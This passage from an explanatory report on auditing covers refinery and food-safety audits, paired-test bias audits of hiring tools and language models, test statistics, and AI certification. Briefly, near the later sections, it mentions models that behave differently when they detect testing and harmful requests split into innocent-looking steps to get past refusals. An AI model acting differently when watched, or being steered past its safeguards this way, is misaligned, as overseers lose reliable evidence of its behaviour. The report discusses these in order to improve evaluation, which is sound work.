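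This is much better evidence than the figures on section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. But the inspectors were government officials who could impose penalties, so private auditors without that power may have less effect. The study also measured ordinary injuries, and its sample of 818 workplaces is far too small to show whether inspections prevent events as rare as refinery explosions.

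### Texas City: a low injury rate at a dangerous refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only a short section near the bottom. Shortly before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, escaped from a vent stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

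The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) distinguishes personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP mostly measured and rewarded personal safety. It tracked the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, counting a death the same as any other injury. A rate like this mostly reflects frequent, minor accidents. Corroded pipes and faulty alarms don't affect it until they hurt someone.

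In July 2004 the Texas City refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that they had their "best ever" injury rate. Three people died in major accidents at the site that year. BP executives considered intervening further, but did not because the injury rate had improved. The federal workplace regulator also concentrated its planned inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had visited the refinery several times, mainly after deaths, without identifying the likelihood of a catastrophe. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations of safety law, and BP paid a fine of $21 million.

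BP had also sent auditors from its other sites to examine process safety at the refinery in 2001 and 2004. Each audit lasted a week and covered a sample of the refinery's units. The auditors concentrated on management systems and did little to check how people worked in practice. They still found many of the faults that later contributed to the explosion. In 2001 they reported that operating procedures were out of date and that safety recommendations had been open since 1993. In 2004 they reported that many relief valves lacked engineering documents, a problem that had been known at the refinery for around ten years.

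None of the findings mentioned the unit that exploded. The refinery's computer records showed that the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. This was a clear warning, but managers had not reviewed the records. An auditor who compared the start-up procedure with data from a few real start-ups would probably have noticed the difference.

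The refinery needed better follow-up as well as better audits. It aimed to complete 90% of its process-safety actions on time, but its on-time rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager pointed out that the rate had fallen since managers' bonuses stopped depending on it in 2003.

The Board traced these failures to the refinery's safety culture, which it defined most simply as "the way we do things around here". A longer definition from Britain's Health and Safety Executive covers the values, attitudes, skills and habits that determine how committed an organisation is to safety and how well it manages it. According to Mökander, safety audits mainly aim to assess and improve this culture. Culture is harder to assess than equipment, but auditors can look for evidence of it in what people do, such as whether workers report near misses and whether managers respond.

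BP had this kind of evidence too. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City and interviewed 112. Workers described pressure to put production first and an unusually strong fear of catastrophe. The consultants also warned of a "check the box" mentality, in which staff completed the paperwork and stopped thinking about the risk. The managers accepted these findings in January 2005, but the explosion two months later left them little time to act. BP was also cutting the refinery's budget.

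The Board found that staff had marked an outdated start-up procedure as current. They had also recorded overfilling the tower as not credible. If BP had written a safety case from that analysis, it would have omitted the main cause of the disaster.

### Peanut Corporation of America: high scores before an outbreak

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products to food manufacturers. In 2008 and 2009 its products caused a salmonella outbreak that sickened at least 691 people, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). In a statement published by SooToday as *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*, Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional investigation, said nine people had died.

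Peanut Corporation's factory in Blakely, Georgia, had passed two audits in the spring of 2008. Food Engineering reports that the audit firm AIB gave it 910 points out of 1,000 in March, a "superior" rating, and that a second firm gave it 91 out of 100 in April. AIB also rated the company's Texas plant "superior", and investigators later found salmonella there. Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that the food company had relied on AIB's audits of the Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008, according to Supermarket News. Peanut Corporation had hired the auditors itself, and Medical Xpress (2009) reports that Stupak called this an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest".

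Audits of this type are supposed to cover the supplier's safety programme and its laboratory results for bacteria, as well as the cleanliness of the building, according to a New York Times article quoted by Perishable Pundit. Food Engineering reports that seven tests were positive for salmonella in early 2008, and that the company shipped the products after new tests came back negative.

A negative retest is weak evidence that a batch is safe, because bacteria can be unevenly spread through it. If one sample in ten from a contaminated batch would test positive, a single retest would miss the contamination 90% of the time. An auditor who obtained every result directly from the laboratory could have asked why the company trusted the second test more than the first.

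Some people in the industry thought critics expected too much. A columnist in Quality Assurance Magazine argued that private auditors were never meant to uncover dishonesty among a supplier's senior managers, and have no legal power to demand particular documents. This describes the auditors' powers fairly, but customers such as Kellogg relied on the audits to decide whether food was safe. The SEC had not accepted a similar defence from the auditors in the McKesson case.

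Nestlé's experience also suggests that auditors could have found serious problems without legal powers. Nestlé sent its own auditors to Peanut Corporation plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from the company. The comparison is inexact because conditions may have changed between those visits and 2008. But Nestlé's auditors worked for the business that would have to recall its products if they missed something.

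A high score can also mislead the people who rely on it even when it is accurate. In 2011 an auditor rated Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, "superior" a few weeks before its cantaloupes were linked to a deadly listeria outbreak. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports a congressional finding that the auditor had graded the farm only against basic industry standards, not the federal government's safety guidance for fresh produce.

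## Testing what the system does

Technology-focused auditors took their main method, the paired test, from social scientists who study discrimination. Researchers send out applicants who match in every respect except one, and count how often each succeeds. They use this test because employers know things about ordinary applicants that researchers do not, so comparing the jobs that Black and white workers end up with does not settle whether employers discriminate.

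### Paired applications

Social scientists ran such experiments from the 1950s, but *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the original "audit studies" to US government economists who tested landlords for racial discrimination in the 1970s. In many early studies, two people acting as "testers", one Black and one white, asked about the same flat or applied for the same job. Researchers matched them on age, height and clothing, but two people always differ in more than race. The testers also knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Testers were expensive, so a study might depend on a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could distort the result.

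The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided these problems by sending résumés instead of people. They took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and moved each one to the other city by replacing Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, or the reverse. They used birth records to find first names that were much more common among one race, then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but many people did not recognise as such.

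Researchers testing employers for racial bias answered most job advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Separate voicemail numbers let them track which applicants employers called back for an interview. Across 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names got a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, nothing else about the résumés can explain the gap.

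Much of a paired test can be uninformative. Of 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white-sounding names in 111 cases and the Black-sounding names in 46. If employers had ignored the names, those 157 cases should have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

A stronger résumé also helped white applicants more than Black applicants. It raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

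Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their test measured callbacks and could not show the resulting gaps in job offers or wages. They also pointed out that a name only suggests race, and some employers may have missed the suggestion. The test covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, and employers who hire through personal contacts may behave differently.

### From employers to algorithms

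Researchers soon tried similar tests on software. According to course slides from Penn HCI, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that a Google search for a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than one for a white-sounding name to bring up an advertisement hinting at an arrest record.

Sandvig and colleagues argued that researchers should test internet platforms systematically. One of their examples is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system. Its staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour their own airline. When Congress asked about this, the company's president said that preferential display was why it had built the system. In 1984 US regulators required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

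Disclosure of this kind makes possible the first of the five designs that Sandvig and colleagues describe:

| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Behaviour also depends on the data, and complex code is hard to interpret |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what the platform showed them, or collects it with their consent | Users misremember, and groups of users differ in many ways at once |
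| Scraping audit | Sends many automated queries | Without random assignment, causes are hard to establish |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen characteristics | The fake accounts may break the law or the platform's terms, and may disturb the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to make set queries and save the results | Recruiting enough people can be expensive |

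They doubted that reading code would reveal much. The discussion site Reddit had published part of its ranking algorithm, but expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what it did. Some resorted to feeding it data and watching the output. A modern language model is even harder to read, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

The sock puppet audit is closest to the résumé experiment, since the auditor controls who each "user" appears to be. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced version, mainly because researchers who used automated accounts faced legal risk under American computer-misuse law. Developers of language models have since made this kind of testing easier by selling access to them, so anyone with an account can send thousands of queries. Queries alone still leave a lot hidden, so this report discusses access separately.

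An algorithm audit also differs from the older studies in its target. The housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords, so no single landlord mattered much. An auditor of a search engine investigates one company, which may well resist. But the audit wastes less of other people's time than the résumé experiment, which took up the time of real employers who had not consented to it.

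### The steps of a test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a CV-screening tool built on a language model treats women worse than men. The auditor has to start with the harm, which here is that the tool rejects a woman it would have passed on to the recruiter if she had been a man. The auditor therefore measures whether the tool passes or rejects each applicant, not the scores it gives, because women could score slightly lower without any change in who clears the cut-off. The auditor compares men with women, and may also split each group by race, since the tool could treat Black women and white women differently.

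The auditor next collects 2,000 realistic CVs for the jobs in question and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Several names for each sex are better than one, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. Many of the CVs should be close to the cut-off, because a CV that the tool would reject under either name does not show whether the name can affect the decision.

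The auditor then submits every version separately and in random order, using the same model version and instructions as the employer. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the auditor also submits some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how often the decision changes by itself.

Suppose the tool makes the same decision on both versions in 1,860 of 2,000 pairs. It passes only the man in 90 pairs and only the woman in 50, a net difference of 40 pairs, or 2 percentage points. If the names made no difference, the 140 unequal pairs should split roughly 70 to 70, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 90 is more than three standard deviations above 70, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points.

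The report should give that interval as well as the 2%, and identify the model version, the instructions and the date. It should also list every comparison the auditor made. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone equally.

Sandvig and colleagues point out that researchers keep audit studies "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them" because the studies often end up in court. Counting the pairs that were treated unequally meets that standard fairly well.

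A paired test can also miss real disadvantages. If the tool marks down career breaks, and more women than men have them, the tool puts women at a disadvantage. But the auditor would find no difference, because both versions of a CV with a career break lose the same number of points. To detect this kind of effect, the auditor has to look at the results for real applicants.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

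Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to an employer, and its tool selects 60 of the women and 120 of the men. The selection rates are 15% for women and 20% for men. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75.

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A hiring practice has an adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The tool's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold. New York City's bias-audit law also uses impact ratios.

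The auditor also needs to know whether chance could have produced the gap. A common test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 18%:

z = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/400 + 1/600)) ≈ 2.0

If the employer had only a quarter as many applicants, with the same selection rates, the impact ratio would be the same but the evidence would be much weaker:

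| | 1,000 applicants | 250 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 60 of 400 | 15 of 100 |
| Men selected | 120 of 600 | 30 of 150 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal | about 4% | about 31% |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.57 to 0.995 | 0.43 to 1.32 |

With 1,000 applicants, the auditor can say that the observed ratio is below four-fifths and that a gap this large would be unusual if the tool selected men and women at equal rates, but cannot be as confident that the tool's long-run ratio is below four-fifths, because the interval extends almost to 1. With 250 applicants, the auditor can report the ratio but has too little data to tell whether the tool favours men, women or neither. Reporting this result as "no evidence of bias" without giving the interval would be a mistake.

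The ratio does not explain the gap in either case. The men may have had more of the experience the job needs, or the tool may have relied on something irrelevant. The auditor could combine the ratio with a paired test, compare applicants with similar qualifications, or check whether the tool's scores predict job performance equally well for both sexes.

The four-fifths rule can also miss large differences. If a tool rejects 10% of women and 2% of men, the selection rates are 90% and 98%. The ratio is 0.92, which passes the rule, even though women are five times as likely to be rejected. With very large samples, the significance test can flag small differences. If a tool selects 20% of 100,000 men and 19.4% of 100,000 women, z is about 3.4, although the ratio is 0.97. An auditor needs to report both the size of a gap and the uncertainty about it.

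The rule's official status in the United States has recently changed. According to OPM, the federal personnel office, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines containing the rule were unlawful and encouraged race-conscious decisions. OPM has removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that in December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment-discrimination law, approved a final rule rescinding them. Congress wrote liability for adverse impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so the EEOC cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidelines. The impact ratio is still a useful measure, but an American auditor can no longer treat 0.8 as a threshold the EEOC endorses.

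### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are too rare to compare between groups. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives a user instructions that could kill someone, and sees no failures in 3,000 tests. The true failure rate could be zero, or failures could be rare enough that the tests happened to miss them.

To find out how high the rate could be, let p be the probability of failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

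(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The financial auditor's clean sample of 60 payments follows the same rule, since 3/60 equals the tolerable rate of 5%.

For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a billion uses of the chatbot could produce up to about a million failures. To lower the bound to 1,000 failures in a billion uses, the auditor would need about three million clean tests. No realistic number of random tests could rule out a failure that happens once in a billion uses.

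Even this bound is too low if the tests are not independent. An auditor might write 30 scenarios and have a computer rephrase each one 100 times. If a model handles all versions of a scenario the same way, the auditor effectively has 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The bound also doubles if the software that grades the answers misses half of the failures.

The tests must also resemble real use. Malicious users choose their prompts deliberately and may try hundreds of variations until one works, so auditors also search for failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. Red-teaming finds rare faults much more efficiently, but its results are little help in estimating how often ordinary users will encounter them.

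A similar problem affects tests of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. More tests of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not rule out that possibility.

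### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-known output audits. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified photographs of faces as male or female. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and skin type.

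The programs classified between 88% and 94% of all the faces correctly. But darker-skinned women made up only about a fifth of the collection, so the overall figures concealed very high error rates for them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the same programs for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Program | Errors for lighter-skinned men, 2018 paper | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2018 paper | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2019 paper |
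|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Even Microsoft's perfect score for lighter-skinned men has some uncertainty. The collection contained about 385 of them, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the error rate. That uncertainty is small compared with the 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women.

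All three companies made large improvements, though IBM's program still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, similar to the rates for the original three before the audit.

This suggests, but does not prove, that publicity pushed the named companies to act. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs at the time of the first audit, and the named companies might have been improving their programs anyway. The retest also used the same photographs, so it cannot show how far the improvement extends to other faces. However, the follow-up showed that the programs' outputs had changed, which a company's announcement of a fix could not have shown.

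Mökander places audit studies such as *Gender Shades* in a tradition of activist research, in which researchers try to expose injustice and provoke a reaction. Outside researchers have less reason to be lenient with a company, but they may choose the tests most likely to produce a striking result, so readers need to see the full method.

### Paired CVs and language models

Auditors have returned to the résumé experiment to test language models, because employers can use these models to read applications. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage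 points.

How an auditor presents CVs can change the result. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models favoured the women, but this advantage almost disappeared when he asked them to rate one CV at a time. Most models also tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt, so an auditor who always listed the man first could mistake this position bias for a preference for men.

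*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) investigated whether simple tests resemble real hiring. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate could remove measured bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the instruction not to discriminate, interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

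The studies found that models often favoured women, but their results for Black men differ. They used different models, prompts and measures, so this can happen without any of the studies being wrong. It is too general to say that language models are biased either against Black applicants or in their favour. An employer needs a test of its own model, with its own instructions and a representative set of CVs, and has to repeat it when the vendor changes the model. Companies have already replaced many of the models in these studies.

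### Does the test measure the harm?

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. *Gender Shades* measured how often programs misclassified a person's sex, but a person might be more worried that the police will arrest her because a program has matched her face to somebody else's. Poor performance on one task is a reason to check the other, but the error rates for one do not apply to the other. *Gender Shades* also used official portraits of politicians, which are usually clear and well lit, and a program might make many more mistakes with blurred images from a security camera.

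Test results are weaker evidence about harm when auditors cannot reproduce the danger. An auditor cannot ethically find out whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons by letting them try, so developers have used written questions about laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models had rapidly reached the top scores on publicly described tests, including tests designed to capture practical laboratory skills. But the tests leave out many real-world complications, so high scores do not establish how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. An auditor could get better evidence by giving volunteers a harmless laboratory task, with and without a model's help, and comparing their success rates.

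Tests can also fall behind the way people use a system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluators treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. Models now also work as agents that run software and carry out long tasks. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single message might still help when the request is split into 40 innocent-looking steps. An auditor who tests only single messages would miss this.

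If a system is already in use, the auditor can check how realistic the test inputs are by comparing them with a sample of real ones. In the hiring example, the auditor would compare the length, layout and occupations of the test CVs with those of real applications. If half of the real applicants send scanned documents and every test CV is a clean text file, the auditor has not tested the software that reads scans. Realistic inputs are also useful for testing the most capable models, because some of them behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The auditor can also follow real applicants beyond screening to see whether a gap at that stage persists in interviews and job offers, but this requires the employer's records and usually its cooperation.

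### What companies do with the findings

Outside testing of the most capable models has grown quickly, though it protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

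*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happened after such tests. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

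They then looked for public evidence that companies had responded. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

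The 86% may include findings that companies did not ignore. The definition is strict, so a finding counts towards the 86% even if the company fixed the fault without announcing it, announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, or already knew about the problem. The figure is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on outside evaluations, because in most cases neither the public nor the evaluator can tell a silent fix from no fix.

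The Belfer Center team compared these arrangements with oversight in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the repairs. Some of this verification could be as simple as running the original test again on the next version, as Raji and Buolamwini did, and adding new inputs in case the company has fixed only the published examples. If the fault is still there, the evaluator will need the company's internal records to find out who received the first report and what they decided to do.

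## Examining how the organisation works

Internal records of this kind are the main evidence in a process-oriented audit, along with interviews.

Suppose a developer says that it reviews the risks before every model release. It made 60 releases last year. The auditor wants to know whether the reviews took place, and whether they could have stopped a dangerous release.

### Scope and criteria

The auditor and the developer first have to agree what counts as a release. The developer may have only new models in mind, but retraining an existing model, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools can also affect how it behaves. If the scope leaves out these updates, the developer could keep its promise while sending risky ones to customers unreviewed. The scope should also state whether the audit covers models that only the developer's own staff use.

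The auditor then needs criteria precise enough to check. "A prior risk review" could mean a two-week examination or a five-minute conversation. If the developer's written procedure requires a reviewer from outside the product team to assess the risks and sign a form before any customer can use the model, the auditor can check each file against that rule. If the procedure doesn't specify a reviewer or a deadline, the auditor can report that gap before opening any files.

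### Following one release from start to finish

The auditor reads the procedure, the review forms and the minutes of release meetings, then asks staff how a release happens in practice. Open questions are better than yes-or-no questions, which staff can answer without thinking. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends asking engineers to describe how they assess risks. An auditor might also ask about the last release that a review delayed. If nobody can remember one, either no release needed a delay or the reviews have little effect.

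Next the auditor picks one release and traces it through the test logs, emails, review form and deployment log, which records when the model went live. Suppose testers found on Monday that the model sometimes recommended dangerous drug doses. The product manager left this out of the summary he sent to the reviewer on Wednesday, and the reviewer signed the form on Thursday. According to the deployment log, customers had been using the model since Tuesday.

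Staff broke a sensible rule by signing late, so the control did not operate. The missing test result points to a flaw in the control's design, because the procedure let the product team decide what the reviewer saw. Staff could have followed the procedure for all 60 releases without the reviewer ever learning about the drug doses. Accountants also test both the design and the operation of controls.

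The auditor judges the design by checking whether the reviewer has the information, time and expertise to assess a release and the authority to stop it. The auditor could also add the file of an old release with a known fault to the reviewer's work, without telling the reviewer, and see whether the reviewer notices the fault. The auditor needs records from many releases to judge whether the control operated all year.

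### Sampling the other releases

Suppose three of the 60 releases broke the rule, and the auditor checks 20 at random. There is a 40/60 chance that the first of the three is outside the sample. If it is, the chance is 39/59 for the second, and then 38/58 for the third. The chance of missing all three is therefore:

(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.29

An auditor who samples a third of the releases would still have a 29% chance of finding nothing wrong. Larger samples help, but slowly:

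| Releases sampled | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 38 | 4.5% |
| 58 | 0% |

The developer's claim covers every release, so one exception makes it false. If there were only one exception among the 60 releases, a sample of 20 would miss it two times out of three. With only 60 releases, the auditor should check each one for a signature dated before the model went live, which takes a few minutes per release. Judging how good the reviews were takes longer, so the auditor should use a sample for that.

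To catch releases that nobody reviewed, the auditor should take the list of releases from the deployment log, not from the folder of completed reviews. The auditor can also pick out releases that staff probably rushed, such as emergency fixes or launches just before a holiday. Like red-teaming, targeting such releases is a good way to find violations but not to estimate how common they are.

### Grading the findings and checking the repairs

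Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity, and they grade it as major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. If a director waived three reviews to meet launch dates, that would probably be major, because the director could do it again. Forgetting to date the form for a review that was otherwise done properly would probably be minor.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, summarises how these bodies handle findings. The auditor records each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence, and checks the facts with the company. The auditor does not suggest a cause or a solution. This can frustrate a company that wants advice, but an auditor who proposed the solution would later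 have to judge their own work.

The company has to correct the immediate problem and remove its cause. Here it could carry out the overdue reviews of the three releases, then change its deployment software so that no model can go live without a signed form. At the follow-up, the auditor could ask an engineer to try releasing a dummy model without the form.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

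Many companies have no detailed AI procedure for an auditor to check. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) is an identical national edition. To conform, an organisation has to:

- define which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
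- set its own criteria for acceptable risk, then assess and treat its AI risks;
- assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse;
- set AI objectives, which should be measurable if practicable;
- carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct nonconformities.

The organisation also compares its controls with a reference list in an annex. Mohandas counts 38 controls in the list, under nine objectives. The organisation can leave some out, but it has to justify each omission in a document called a statement of applicability.

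Certification under the standard is voluntary and has two stages. According to IAS, the certifier first reviews the documents and checks whether the company is ready, then visits to check whether the system works in practice. Before it can be certified, the company must resolve any major nonconformities and have an accepted plan for resolving minor ones. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision. The certifier returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment in the third year.

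ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for the certifiers themselves (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its final draft prohibits them from advising certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". Certifiers must specify what their staff need to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's industry, though an audit team can pool its members' expertise.

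A certificate is still weak evidence about how a particular model behaves. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool decides that an impact ratio of 0.7 is acceptable, and its tool scores 0.75. The certifier can confirm that the vendor considered the risk, set a minimum ratio, measured the tool's ratio and met the minimum. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum itself. The vendor has to commit to meeting legal requirements, but IAS notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, and the vendor can replace the model between annual visits.

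Under the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, certifying an AI product is a separate process that can use the management-system certificate as one piece of evidence. A buyer should therefore read the certificate's scope, ask for the statement of applicability, and request test results for the version on sale.

### An internal audit before launch

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure that a company's own auditors could use while a product is still in development. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages, and illustrated it with two invented projects. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other was a tool that screens families for child abuse.

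1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use, the company's principles and the people the system could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They identify who built the system and who makes decisions about it, interview them, and start a list of ways it could fail. A false alarm from the screening tool could separate a family, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth might ignore people who smile differently, including some autistic people.
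3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the design documents, a "datasheet" describing the training data and a "model card" describing the model's performance and intended uses. In the photo-booth example, only about 22% of the faces in the data belong to people over 46. Sometimes the auditors have to write missing documents themselves.
4. **Testing.** They try inputs chosen to trigger the failures on the list, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
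5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree repairs with the engineers and write the report.

The engineers might retrain the photo booth's model on more varied faces and ask users for permission before switching it on. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool.

The procedure includes output tests, but the auditors choose them knowing how the system works and how it could cause harm. The procedure does not specify which products to audit or how similar the error rates for different groups should be. Because both projects are invented, they cannot show whether the procedure prevents harm. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management.

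### Three lines of responsibility

The three lines model, which is common in banking, addresses part of this problem by separating the people who take risks from those who oversee them and those who audit both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies it to AI companies. For a model release, the work might divide like this:

| Line | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Research and product managers, with their engineers | Test the model, fix faults and propose the release |
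| Oversight functions | Risk, security and compliance staff | Set the review procedure, challenge the results and refuse unsafe releases |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Check whether managers and oversight staff did their jobs |

A team's place in the table depends on what it does, not what it is called. A "safety team" that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing management's work, so someone else should judge whether the training succeeded. Internal auditors should not approve releases, because they would then share responsibility for the decisions they examine.

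*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit at the companies with the most capable models. Internal audit depends on a board that is willing to overrule managers. If the chief executive controls the board, an auditor who reports to the board has no real independence from the chief executive. Extra layers of checking can also make everyone less careful if each assumes that another has checked, much as Piper Alpha's managers took a lack of bad news to mean that the permit system worked.

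### The AstraZeneca audit

For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent its AI audit. They attended meetings and interviewed 18 people. The company had published five ethics principles in November 2020, covering matters such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. In late 2021 an outside firm, which Mökander and Floridi cannot name because of a confidentiality agreement, examined the company's overall AI governance and several individual projects in depth.

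The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, or nearly four people working full time. Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch" because nobody tested the models or examined code and datasets in detail. One employee questioned what the audit had to do with AI.

Defining the scope was difficult. Some managers argued that their teams used long-established statistics, not AI. The company settled on a list of examples instead of a definition. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test. This approach was practical, but it did not produce a complete inventory of AI systems. The auditors therefore could not draw a random sample and relied on the business to identify projects, even though managers who choose projects for an audit have a reason to pick well-run ones.

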